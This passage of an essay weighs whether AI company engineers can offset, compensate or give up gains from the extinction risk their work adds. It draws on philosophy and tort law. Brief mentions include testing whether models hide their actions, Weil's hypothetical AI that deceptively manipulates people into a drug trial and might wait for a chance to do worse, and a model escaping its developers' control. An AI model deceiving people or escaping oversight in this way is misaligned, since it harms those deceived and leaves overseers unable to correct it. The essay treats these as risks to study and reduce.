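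| Step | One day a week on safety | $500,000 in shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added risk | 66 expected deaths, for four-fifths of a job | 82 expected deaths |
| Offset | Testing whether models hide their actions | Grants to outside evaluators |
| After allowing for failure | Must aim to prevent 131 | Must aim to prevent 164 |
| After allowing for what would have happened anyway | Must aim to prevent 262 | Must aim to prevent 328 |

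Whether 262 is realistic depends on how a day of safety work compares with a day of capabilities work. Ignoring replacement, each weekday of capabilities work adds a fifth of 1,640 expected deaths, or 328. The first engineer's safety day therefore has to remove about 80% as much risk as one of her capabilities days adds, which doesn't sound impossible. But if colleagues would do 95% of her safety work without her, as they would with her other work, her safety day has to aim to prevent 2,624 expected deaths, eight times what a capabilities day adds. She should therefore look for safety work that nobody else is doing.

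The second engineer's grants would have to prevent one expected death for about every $1,500. Charity evaluators usually estimate that malaria nets save a life for around $5,000, so her grants would have to be more than three times as cost-effective as one of the best-studied charities. Some donors think AI safety easily meets that standard because eight billion lives are at stake, and they may be right, but nobody can check. If her added risk is at the top of the range given earlier, about 3,300 expected deaths, her grants would have to prevent one expected death for every $38.

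If the second engineer spent the same money on malaria nets, she would save about 100 lives, on much better evidence. That is more than the 82 deaths she expects to cause, but the donation would not offset her contribution to AI risk, even though it would do a great deal of good.

A group of employees needs to offset more than the sum of these individual amounts. Berkey notes that one passenger makes much less difference to a flight's emissions than her proportionate share of them, but that offset schemes have good reason to charge for the share. Otherwise, most of the flight's emissions would remain even if every passenger bought an offset. If all 5,000 employees in the example offset 82 expected deaths each, they would offset 410,000 in total, a twentieth of the 8.2 million their company adds. Each would have to offset 1,640 to cancel the company's effect.

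### Whether a full offset makes the work permissible

Even if the engineer's safety work cancels all the risk she adds, people can object that she could have done it without the work that added the risk. John and colleagues make this objection to offsetters like Nikita, who could have paid for the trees without flying. They think views that judge acts by their consequences will usually condemn the flight for this reason.

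John and colleagues note an exception for someone who can afford the offset only because of the harmful act, such as a business traveller who earns a great deal from the trip. An engineer who donates shares she has only because of her job is in the same position. They doubt that such cases are really offsetting and suggest that the person is choosing the lesser evil. That seems a fair description of some AI careers, but it justifies the job only if the engineer donates enough and the money does more good than the job does harm. She can't assume that it will.

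John and colleagues also give a general argument against offsets that help people other than the victims. If a donation can make a minor wrong permissible, it would be arbitrary to deny that a donation could do the same for a slightly worse wrong, and then for one slightly worse again. After enough steps, a donation could make Marvin's arson permissible. To avoid this, they conclude that such offsets never make a wrong permissible.

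This argument is weaker than it looks. The same reasoning would imply that nobody is tall, since adding a millimetre never turns a short person into a tall one. It may be possible to offset small wrongs but not terrible ones, even if nobody can say exactly where the line is.

The engineer's work is hard to place on that scale. It adds one in a hundred million to each person's chance of dying, about the risk of a car journey of two or three miles, and few people would complain about that. But she imposes this risk on everyone alive without asking, and the expected deaths come to 82. An offset that covers all of them removes the most serious complaint against her, but it doesn't show that the work was worth doing.

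A retired engineer with years of past work to answer for can't undo it, so the objection that she could have donated or done safety work without doing harm no longer helps her decide what to do. Offsetting is most useful to people in her position. It is a weaker reason to start or stay in an AI job.

### Donation pledges and subscriptions

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their donations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, committing to give away most of his fortune.

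These promises are generous, but they aren't offsets in themselves. Amodei presented his as a response to the concentration of wealth that AI may cause, not as a way to cancel risk. A pledge also doesn't reduce risk until somebody spends the money, so a founder who intends to give most of it away in old age would miss the period he says is dangerous. Donors may also choose any cause, and money given to medical research could save many people without making AI safer.

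A charity that evaluates AI companies and keeps a large donated shareholding in one of them will lose money if it publishes bad news about that company. It should sell the shares as soon as it can, and the donor should not choose which models it examines.

Customers could offset too. Suppose the company in the example earns $24 billion a year, and a subscriber pays it $240. If we divide the company's 8.2 million expected deaths among its customers in proportion to what they pay, her share is 0.082 deaths, a thousandth of the engineer's 82. If $500,000 were the right amount for the engineer, the subscriber would need to give $500, about twice her subscription. That is probably too much, since a single year's customers don't pay for everything the company does. Matching the subscription dollar for dollar would be easier to remember, though that amount has no better basis. For someone who hardly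 uses the subscription, cancelling it would be simpler.

### Safety work that speeds up development

A large advantage of safety research as an offset is that it lasts. In the model of AI development in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), safety knowledge that a lab gains now keeps reducing the danger from later, stronger AI systems. The model assumes that a lab at full speed puts half its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, a ratio of ten to one. The engineer who gives one day in five to safety does better, with a ratio of four to one.

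However, a company may use the extra safety to move faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deployment as safe only while a company knows how to handle a higher level of capability than it has reached. If a safety team raises the level the company can handle and the company immediately increases capability to match, the safety margin is no wider than before. Faster development also leaves less time for research at each stage.

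Suppose the first engineer's safety day would prevent enough expected deaths to offset her work, but also lets the company release its next model early, which cancels 40% of the benefit. Her safety work would then have to prevent 437 expected deaths, before subtracting the effect of the early release, instead of 262. If the early release causes more expected deaths than the safety work prevents, no amount of this work will offset her contribution, and doing more of it adds to the harm she has to offset.

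Whether safety work offsets a contribution depends more on how the company uses the results than on whether the work is called "safety". A test that leads managers to postpone a release lowers the risk. A filter that lets them sell a model they would otherwise have withheld may lower or raise the risk, depending on what the model can do when the filter fails. Before counting a day of safety work as an offset, an engineer should ask what her managers did the last time her team gave them a good result.

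The order of safety research and development also matters. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a lab that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. The research can't speed anything up there, because the lab has already fixed the path. Gan also points out that later research may be more productive, and that nobody knows how productive safety research is. These are good reasons to discount heavily in the third step, and perhaps to keep some of the money for later years.

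### The argument in "A Climb to Armageddon"

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety measures may make the eventual harm worse even when they work. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because she would climb higher before falling and might die instead of breaking a few bones.

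Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will at some point fail badly, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

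It follows that we shouldn't provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

An optimist denies the first premise, arguing that safety may improve quickly enough to prevent any such failure. The reply is that safety always depends on fallible people and has to be nearly perfect, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI improved safety and increased the potential for harm equally, one bad fluctuation would be enough to cause a failure.

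Someone else might accept that AI will fail but try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues think this is usually harder than preventing the failure, since nobody can bring back the dead. They concede that some measures do both. For example, handles fixed to a rock face would make a climber fall less often and give her something to grab when she did fall.

Others object that the argument looks only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be much bigger. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the terrorist, but deny that anyone can be sure that an AI catastrophe will happen whatever we do. They add that if AI seems safe, it may attract more funding, which could bring the catastrophe forward.

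A LessWrong reader, in *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, objects that the main safety measure many people want is to pause or stop AI development. This is a good reply, because persuading the climber to come down is also a safety measure and doesn't take her any higher.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which is much stronger than the evidence supports. If safety work cuts the chance of a disaster from 60% to 50%, it does good on balance unless it also makes the disaster more than 20% worse. The second premise also has a limit, which Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in the climber's case. Once she is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing further makes the fall no worse. If AI were already powerful enough to kill everyone, delaying its failure would give people more years to live without making the disaster worse, unless AI could do something worse than kill them.

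The argument is still useful to an engineer choosing an offset, because some safety work is like chalk, such as making a model reliable enough for a bank to trust it with more accounts. Tests that find failures while models are still weak are less like chalk, as are ways of shutting a model down and donations to a campaign for binding limits.

### Moral licensing

An engineer who has offset her work may feel entitled to take more risks. Psychologists call this moral licensing, and the best-known evidence for it comes from a 2001 study by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller. Some participants first chose among job applicants, the strongest of whom was a woman or a Black man. They were later more willing than other participants to say that a different job suited men or white people better.

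In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 932 people in the United States. The effect was close to zero for the question about ethnicity and reversed for the question about gender.

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) may explain why such results vary. It combines 115 experiments with 21,770 participants in total. After correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, people who had done something good behaved about half a standard deviation worse afterwards if somebody was observing them, and no worse if nobody was. The paper's explanation is that people who have earned a good reputation can behave slightly less well without losing it.

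The comparison is between different experiments, so something other than observation might explain the difference. The experiments also measure small lapses, and Rotella and colleagues don't expect anyone to steal a car after giving to charity. The experiments provide little evidence about whether an engineer who donates her shares will be less willing to object to a dangerous release three years later.

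If Rotella and colleagues are right, a public pledge is more likely than an anonymous donation to make someone careless. But a public pledge may also encourage coworkers to give, and John and colleagues think that people who cause a harm have some duty to show that they oppose it. The engineer could publish her donation with her estimate of the risk she adds, including the part she hasn't covered, which would make it harder to use the donation as proof that she has done enough.

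Her donations also shouldn't affect whether she stays. If she has given a friend a list of conditions for leaving, the friend should ignore her donations when judging whether any condition has been met.

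## Compensating the people put at risk

An engineer who can't offset all the risk she has added might try to pay the people she has endangered. To do that, she needs to know who has lost something and when she could pay them.

In the worked example, the 82 expected deaths all come from human extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. The contributor would therefore have to pay everyone now for a danger that may never harm them. Smaller disasters leave survivors who can be compensated afterwards. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, somebody can still pay the injured patients and the families of those who died.

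Ferretti, in *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation*, describes two usual options, paying everyone exposed to a risk or paying only the people it eventually harms. Paying in advance works badly when there are survivors. Suppose a company gives every shopkeeper in a city $50 for accepting a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $500,000 in a blackout. The payment is fair on average, but it would be callous to tell a ruined shopkeeper that she has already had her $50. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a similar objection to the theory that a risky practice is acceptable if each person could reasonably have agreed to it beforehand. Survivors should therefore receive compensation for what they actually lose, and advance payment matters mainly for the risk of extinction.

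### Whether a risk is itself a loss

Suppose ten years pass and AI kills nobody. Many people think a victim of wrongdoing has a claim to compensation only if she has been harmed, so what the engineer owes may depend on whether being put at risk is itself a harm.

Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that a risk of harm is not itself a harm. He considers "pure" risks, which never lead to the harm they threaten and which the people at risk never know about. In his first case, Beth secretly points a revolver at Adam and pulls the trigger. She believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. Beth wrongs Adam, but the 1 in 6 chance of killing him exists only in her mind, and Rowe thinks nothing in her mind can set back Adam's interests.

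In another case the chance is real. Beth connects a loaded gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls, and the gun will fire at Adam if the machine draws number 13. The risk exists only while the balls are tumbling. Even then, someone looking after Adam's interests would pay nothing to remove it if they knew from a perfect predictor that number 13 wouldn't come up. Rowe concludes that the risk doesn't harm Adam, although imposing it is still wrong.

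Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the result depends on how we understand probability. He takes the risk to be the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would have if she knew all the relevant facts. A woman with an undiscovered heart condition is then at risk whatever anybody thinks, and her interest in safety suffers even if the condition never troubles her. If a perfect predictor could know that number 13 wouldn't come up, Adam was never at risk, so the example shows nothing about people who are.

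Stefánsson's reply seems sound, but it makes the engineer's debt almost impossible to establish. If AI turns out to be harmless, an ideal reasoner might have known that all along, in which case the engineer put nobody at risk. Rowe points out that people can rarely tell whether, or how much, they are imposing an objective risk.

Others reach Stefánsson's conclusion with different arguments. Placani, in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that intentionally imposing a risk on people who haven't consented can both wrong and harm them. This argument applies more clearly to a gunman than to an engineer who hopes her model is safe. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the unpopular view that people can be harmed just by being exposed to a risk they don't want.

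The philosopher David McCarthy avoids the dispute by holding people liable for imposing a risk whether or not the risk is a harm. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* (2005) gives one argument for his view, which is that the usual rule depends on luck. If two drivers are equally careless and only one hits a child, it seems arbitrary that only one has to pay. This is a serious argument, but a legal system has good reason to put up with the luck, because the injured child needs the money much more than the pedestrians who got home safely.

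A pure risk therefore seems to give people a fairly weak claim to money. But AI risk isn't pure for everyone. Someone who sleeps badly or decides not to have children because of extinction forecasts has suffered a loss that Rowe would count separately from the risk. The engineer's part in that loss is tiny and hard to distinguish from that of the people who publicise the forecasts.

### When the work was justified

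A contributor may say that she owes nobody anything because she was right to do the work. The shipowners in a famous American case made a similar argument. In November 1905 their steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By the time the crew had finished, the wind was blowing at 50 miles an hour and no tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, doing $500 worth of damage to the dock.

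In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that keeping a ship tied to a dock during a storm was good seamanship. But it made the shipowners pay for the damage to the dock, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by holding it there. The court said that a starving man may take food without guilt, but should pay for it when he can.

Two judges dissented because they thought that the damage was an unavoidable accident and that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the danger of storms. People who use AI products may likewise accept some of the risks, but a farmer in Bolivia who has never used one hasn't accepted any.

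The majority also said that the shipowners would have owed nothing if the ropes had snapped without any negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. This gives only weak support to an engineer whose model escaped its developers' control despite every precaution, because the storm was worse than anyone could reasonably have expected, whereas people inside the AI companies have been predicting a catastrophe for years. *Vincent* helps her in another way, because the shipowners paid for a damaged dock and would have had nothing to pay for if the storm had passed without damaging it.

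Steel's *Culpability and Compensation* considers why someone who did nothing wrong should have to pay. If a man can save his life only by damaging a stranger's property, it would be absurd to require him to die. But if he could damage it without paying, the owner's interests would count for very little. Letting him damage it and making him pay gives some weight to the interests of both.

Steel also discusses John Gardner's explanation that a reason for doing something still applies after we fail to do it. A builder who promised to finish a house by Monday, and couldn't through no fault of his own, should still finish it on Tuesday. Similarly, the engineer still has her reason not to endanger people after she has done so. While the danger lasts, she can usually come closest to acting on that reason by reducing the danger, so offsetting seems a better first response than sending people money.

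Compensation and self-defence may have the same moral basis. Christian Thomasius, a German legal theorist of the early eighteenth century, asked why someone who may injure an insane attacker in self-defence may not also take compensation from his property afterwards. Steel thinks compensation and self-defence are more alike than they first appear. If they are, the most a person was obliged to lose to prevent a harm should also limit what she has to pay for it later. A minor contributor who did not have to ruin herself to prevent a catastrophe would then not have to ruin herself to compensate its survivors.

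Philosophers also disagree about who should pay for justified harm. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, reports that many rights theorists hold that only the person who infringes a right has a duty to compensate. Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, argues that a harm can call for compensation even when it was the lesser evil, but that the duty need not fall on whoever caused it. Eggert's view fits AI well if the work is justified because everybody benefits from it. In that case, the public should pay most of the compensation through taxes, and the engineer should contribute some of any extra benefit she has gained.

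### The price of full compensation

At $10 million per expected death, compensation for the 82 deaths in the worked example would be $820 million. An engineer who saved $200,000 a year would need 4,100 years to pay that. Compensation for the proportional figure of 32,800 deaths would be $328 billion.

Divided among 8.2 billion people, the smaller sum is ten cents each and the larger is $40. Ten cents may be fair compensation for a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of death, but delivering it to everyone would cost far more than ten cents a person.

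American regulators use values somewhat above $10 million to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. These values come from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk, so they suit one engineer's part much better than the whole threat. At the $10 million rate, a 10% chance of death would be worth $1 million to each person, but many people would refuse the money. One commenter on *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but someone with $50 million in the bank would not take it for any sum. Each contribution to a risk can therefore have a reasonable price even when no price for the total is acceptable.

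### Giving up the gains

If the engineer can't pay for the risk, she can still give up what she earned by adding to it. In *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, Goodin and Barry defend this remedy, called disgorgement, even for people who have done nothing wrong. They imagine a man who discovers at 50 that his late father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. The applicant who lost the place has had an unhappy life. The son can't return his education, but they think he should pay over what it was worth to him.

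He need not make up the rest of the other man's losses. That duty falls first on the wrongdoer, then on anyone who contributed to the wrong, and if none of them can pay, perhaps on the public. The engineer is a contributor, so if her work was wrong, giving up her gains is only part of what she owes.

Goodin and Barry also consider a case with ten bribed students and one rejected applicant. A tenth of each student's gains might be enough to compensate the applicant, but Goodin and Barry think all ten should give up everything they gained, because each person shouldn't owe less when more people share in a wrong. An engineer in a company of 5,000 therefore can't reduce what she owes by dividing her gains by the number of her colleagues.

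Barry and Wiens argue in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* that benefiting from a wrong is not enough by itself to create a duty to its victims. Susan must return a stolen car that someone gave her, even if she didn't know it was stolen, because keeping it prolongs the wrong. But if she meets a business partner in a café where both are sheltering from a terrorist bomb, she has no special debt to the people the bomb injured, however rich the partnership makes her, because keeping the business doesn't prolong the wrong done to them. By this test, the engineer's landlord can keep the rent.

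The engineer's salary is harder to classify, since no victim has a claim to that particular money. Her duty to give some of it up is better justified by what she did than by what she received. She also differs from the Harvard graduate if she joined for the shares after hearing the warnings. Goodin and Pasternak discuss people like her, who intend to profit from a wrong, in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*.

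Suppose she earns $400,000 a year and could earn $250,000 elsewhere. If she stays four years and her shares are worth $1.4 million, she has gained $2 million before tax, including $600,000 in extra pay. When someone isn't sure whether a gain is tainted, Goodin and Barry suggest giving up a proportion of it that matches the probability that it is. If there is a 30% chance that a $100,000 benefit came from a bribe, the beneficiary would give up $30,000. If the engineer thinks her work was as likely to be wrong as right, she would give up $1 million, about an eighth of one percent of the $820 million.

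Courts sometimes let people keep an undeserved gain if they innocently built their plans around it. Barry and Wiens would deny this excuse to someone who suspected that something was wrong. An engineer who bought a house with her shares after deciding that Hubinger's estimate was plausible can't use the mortgage as a reason to keep the gain, but a colleague who spent the money before taking the risk seriously perhaps can.

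### A common fund or a tax

If the engineer doesn't know whom to pay, Goodin and Barry would still have her give up the money. They suggest any money left over in the Harvard case could go into a fund for future victims or towards preventing more bribery. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* contrasts spending tainted wealth on the damage linked to it with returning it to society's general pool. With AI, it makes more sense to spend the money on the danger it is linked to. Some could go towards prevention, which would also help offset the risk from her work, and some into a reserve for survivors of smaller disasters.

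A fund could pay people who can't win a lawsuit because they can't show which model hurt them. Many countries already use public money to compensate victims of violent crime, but Goodin and Barry know of only one, New Zealand, with a similar scheme for accidents. They argue that paying a little into such schemes is rational because it avoids the risk of bearing a very large loss alone.

If all 5,000 employees in the example paid $20,000 a year, they would raise $100 million. A 1% levy on the company's $24 billion revenue would raise $240 million and would not depend on employees choosing to pay. An engineer who supports a levy accepts that her shares may be worth less. She should still pay something herself until a levy is in place, since legislators may never pass one.

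### Making companies pay

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that American courts should hold AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were careful. Under the usual rule of negligence, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take some reasonable, well-established precaution. After a road accident, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether she needed such a large car. They are similarly unlikely to ask whether a company should have trained a model at all. Weil would treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where whoever does it pays for any harm it causes.

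Strict liability can't deal with extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible long before it had paid full damages. Weil therefore wants courts to award extra damages after a near miss. He imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a drug trial, where some suffer terrible side effects. Its deceit suggests that a more patient system might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. The company would pay for the participants' injuries and for the catastrophe it had risked.

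How well this works depends on how often near misses happen. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, extra damages can account for a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a company can insure, but if there are only ten, they can account for a harm only ten times as large. If a company can insure itself for $10 billion, accounting for a disaster that kills a million people, at $10 million each, takes 1,000 near misses per disaster. Nobody knows the real ratio. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil also concedes that companies might eliminate the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk much.

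Some other experts think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, but he accepts that some contributions are too indirect for any court to address. If a company releases a model that helps its rivals catch up, and one of them rushes out something dangerous, the victims can't realistically sue the first company. An engineer at the first company could therefore have added a good deal to the risk without her employer ever paying for it.

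According to Harvard College (2026), Weil would also require companies to carry liability insurance, with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. The Institute for Law & AI explains that insurers have a commercial reason to reduce their customers' risks, and that car insurers have done this with driver training and monitoring devices. But an ordinary insurer has no commercial reason to reduce the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

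Soares's "apocalypse insurance" is meant to solve this problem. AI companies would now pay everyone they endanger, in proportion to the risk. He argues that risking other people's lives and property without being able to pay for them is an indirect kind of theft.

One commenter roughly priced the risk from a forecast of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and a valuation of the world at twenty times its annual output. On these figures, AI companies would owe about $100 billion a year, and anyone with a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. The engineer in the example, who adds a quarter of that risk, would owe about $250,000 a year, even without counting the value of human life.

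Other commenters objected that a policy that pays out in advance isn't insurance, that nobody agrees on the probability, and that officials could use the scheme to punish people who had harmed nobody. A company might also get around it by promising humanity a slightly larger share of vast future wealth. Soares agreed that the idea was underspecified and said he wasn't proposing it as a policy. The idea is still a useful test of a company's claim that the risk is worth taking, because a company whose expected benefits far exceeded the danger should be able to offer the people at risk something they would accept.

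Supporting strict liability is probably a better use of a contributor's effort than working out a payment to each person put at risk. She can tell legislators what her company could afford to insure, and decline to help it lobby against a strict liability bill.

### Disclosure, apology and testimony

If Rowe is right that imposing a risk can be wrong without being a harm, money isn't the obvious response. People who have lost nothing can still expect someone to tell them what happened and apologise.

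People need to know about a past danger to decide whether to trust the company next time, even though telling them may frighten them. An engineer who knows that an earlier model came close to causing serious harm should press her company to publish an account of the incident, leaving out anything that would help someone repeat it.

A useful apology is specific. The engineer could say what she built, what she knew about the danger at the time and why she carried on. The apology would mean little if she then went straight back to the same work. A contributor who still thinks her work was justified shouldn't apologise for it, because she would be lying. But she can say she regrets that nobody asked the people who bore the risk, and explain her reasoning so that they can dispute it.

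After a smaller disaster, the engineer's testimony may help survivors more than any money she could pay. Weil's scheme depends on courts estimating how much worse a near miss could have been, and the engineer may know how often the model had behaved that way before. She should answer investigators' questions and include her own mistakes, but take legal advice first, because others may use her admissions against her. Apologizing may carry less legal risk than she fears in some places. In England and Wales, for example, an apology does not by itself count as an admission of negligence under the Compensation Act 2006.

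## Whether duties grow with one's share

In the worked example, the average employee of an AI company adds 82 expected deaths, and a subscriber adds about a thousandth as many. If a lead researcher adds fifty times the average, her share is about 50,000 times the subscriber's. It doesn't follow that she owes 50,000 times as much, because although she can give away far more money than the subscriber, she can only resign once.

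There are four main rules for deciding how much each contributor owes:

- Duties are proportional to share, so someone who adds twice as much risk owes twice as much.
- Duties begin above a threshold, like the one Fabre proposes for liability in war, and anyone below it owes nothing.
- Every participant has the same duty, much as Bazargan-Forward holds every soldier who enlists on an unjust side liable.
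- Duties depend on something else, such as what a person knows, the position she holds, what she has gained or how much she can help.

The threshold rule would spare most people a good deal of worry, but it could also excuse every subscriber for contributing little, even if subscribers together supplied all of a company's revenue. The company in the example earns $24 billion a year, which 100 million subscribers could supply at $240 each.

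*Precaution and Fairness* (2018) offers an example of the last rule from environmental policy, proposing that the costs of precautions be shared according to desert, rights and ability to pay.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

The proportional rule seems to assume that one person can cause a harm to a greater degree than another. In *Partial Liability* (2017), Alex Kaiserman applies that idea to tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries. Courts usually make a defendant pay for all of a loss or none of it, but Kaiserman thinks defendants should pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss.

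Beebee and Kaiserman explain how to measure that degree. In their theory, several events together cause an outcome if they are jointly enough to bring it about and none of them is redundant. To find out how much one event contributed, take the probability of the outcome given that event and the background conditions, and divide it by the sum of the same probabilities for all the causes:

contribution of X₁ = P(Y | X₁) / [P(Y | X₁) + P(Y | X₂) + …]

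Suppose a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm. If a crash was 90% likely given his drunkenness and 20% likely given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, and the rain 18%.

By this measure, two people with the same job can contribute very different amounts. Even a worker who tightens screws on a tank may contribute a great deal if the job takes a specialist and he noticed the loose screw by luck. An engineer who restarts training runs usually contributes little, because her colleagues could do it too. But she may contribute a lot on a night when only she knows how to recover a damaged file.

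Beebee and Kaiserman also doubt that a contribution shrinks as the chain of events between an act and its result gets longer. They compare two bombers. One lights a fuse that burns for days before the bomb kills someone. The other's fuse goes out almost at once, but lightning happens to strike the bomb seconds later and sets it off. The bomber with the slow fuse contributed more, because he made the death very likely from the start. An AI engineer can't assume that her contribution is small just because many steps separate her from a disaster.

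Beebee and Kaiserman take no position on whether larger contributors are liable to more harm. Victor Tadros accepts that causing a threat can make someone liable, but denies that contributing more to it makes her liable to more. He tests this by asking which of two contributors we would have stronger reason to kill. Beebee and Kaiserman worry that our answers may track how blameworthy the two people are rather than how liable they are. This is a fair worry about the test, but it gives no positive reason to think that the degree of contribution affects liability.

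Sartorio (2020) argues in *More of a Cause?* that degrees of causation are an illusion. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, she illustrates the problem with a bean dish. The cook uses black beans, though any beans would do, and cilantro, which no other herb can replace. The beans come closer to being enough for the dish, while the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio thinks it makes no sense to ask which contributed more overall. An AI company may likewise depend on 200,000 hours of work that any competent engineer could have done, and on one idea that nobody else would have had.

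Helen Beebee has since come to hold a similar view. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) imagine that one of them had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another put in the most hours on jobs anyone could do, and a third wrote most of the words. The others might be most grateful to the person with the idea but still think she should do the rewriting, because she has done so little of the work.

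They also argue that nobody can reliably combine such measures into one ranking. Suppose Ana is the hardest employee to replace, followed by Ben and then Chloe. Ben worked the longest hours, followed by Chloe and then Ana. Chloe's work made the harm most likely, followed by Ana's and then Ben's. Ana beats Ben on two measures out of three, Ben beats Chloe on two, and Chloe beats Ana on two, so going by the majority of measures produces no ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings breaks at least one of a few plausible conditions, such as that no single ranking should always decide the result. Someone could avoid the problem by scoring and weighting each measure, but would then have to justify the weights.

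Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees can be useful even if different measures of them conflict. They cite experiments in which people grade causes consistently. In one, people rated each business as less of a cause of contamination when more businesses dumped waste, but they were no less confident in their answers. Illari and colleagues nevertheless agree with the sceptics that degrees of causation can't settle degrees of moral responsibility. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, reaches the related conclusion that the leading theories of causation can't capture the causal differences that matter morally.

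### What happens to proportional duties

If the sceptics are right, anyone who says the lead researcher owes more because she was more of a cause has to explain what "more of a cause" means. Baron and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including how much harm she caused, how necessary she was and how negligent she was.

A person's share can differ depending on whether we measure it by harm or by negligence. In one example, two directors bankrupt a company. One loses $1 million through mild carelessness that many directors get away with, and the other loses $100,000 through gross negligence. The first director owes ten times as much if we go by harm, but the second owes more if we go by negligence.

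When a disaster has separate victims, we can measure each contributor's share by the harm they caused. For example, one engineer's fault may have shut down three hospitals and another's only one. This doesn't work for extinction, because it is a single event that can't be divided into parts caused by different people.

This criticism doesn't undermine estimates like the 82 expected deaths, because they measure how much a person changes a probability, and one person can change it more than another whether or not causation comes in degrees. But they can't be a complete measure of responsibility, since someone who carelessly adds 82 expected deaths may owe more than someone who adds 100 after taking every precaution she could think of.

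### How strong a duty is and how much it can demand

A contributor's share might affect how strong their duty is or how demanding it is. A strong duty is one that few other considerations can outweigh, while a demanding one requires a large sacrifice. A builder should leave a job for the afternoon to save a drowning child, so his duty to the child is stronger than his duty to his customer. But his duty to the customer may be more demanding, since he might have to spend most of his savings to finish a house he has promised to build, and few people think he must spend that much on rescuing strangers.

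A small share can weaken neither, one or both:

- A small share weakens neither the strength of the evaluator's duty to tell her manager about a failed safety test nor the sacrifice that duty can demand.
- An office manager's small share limits what she must sacrifice. She need not leave her job if that would ruin her family, but if she is offered the same work and pay next door, she needs a better reason to stay than liking the canteen.
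- Barry and Øverland's Tom has a weaker reason not to tip garden waste into the lake if Robinson will drown anyway, but he should presumably still pay to take the waste elsewhere.
- A subscriber's duty to cancel is both weak and undemanding. Almost any real benefit from the subscription would justify keeping it.

Critics say that even a tiny contribution to a catastrophe is a serious matter. They may be right that trivial reasons don't excuse it, but it doesn't follow that the contributor must give up her career.

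### Jubb's limits on charging contributors

In *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, Jubb asks when people who contribute to a collective harm should pay for it. He starts from the idea that everyone should have as much control over what they may have to pay as is compatible with equal control for others. He concludes that contributors should pay only if they could have avoided contributing without much sacrifice, if paying won't ruin them, and if making them pay won't discourage valuable activities.

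If everyone in a neighbourhood starts shopping at a new supermarket and the local shopkeepers go out of business, each customer has contributed, but checking the effects of every purchase on every shopkeeper would be far too burdensome. Jubb thinks the whole society should support the shopkeepers through a safety net. By contrast, factories that poison a river can choose how to dispose of their waste, and they profit from doing it cheaply. If one factory releases 80% of the effluent and another 20%, they should split the bill in those proportions.

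Jubb argues that the factories should pay based on what they controlled, not on the harm their waste caused. If two equally dangerous chemicals cause different numbers of cancers purely by luck, their makers should still pay according to the amounts they released. His approach therefore doesn't require settling exactly who caused what, which makes it attractive for AI, where an engineer cannot control whether a criminal chooses her company's model or a rival's.

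The condition about discouraging valuable activities matters for safety staff. Jubb points out that doctors who had to pay the full cost of their mistakes would refuse to perform risky operations, and their patients would suffer. If evaluators had to pay for every dangerous fault they missed, few people would take the job, and those who did might refuse to approve anything.

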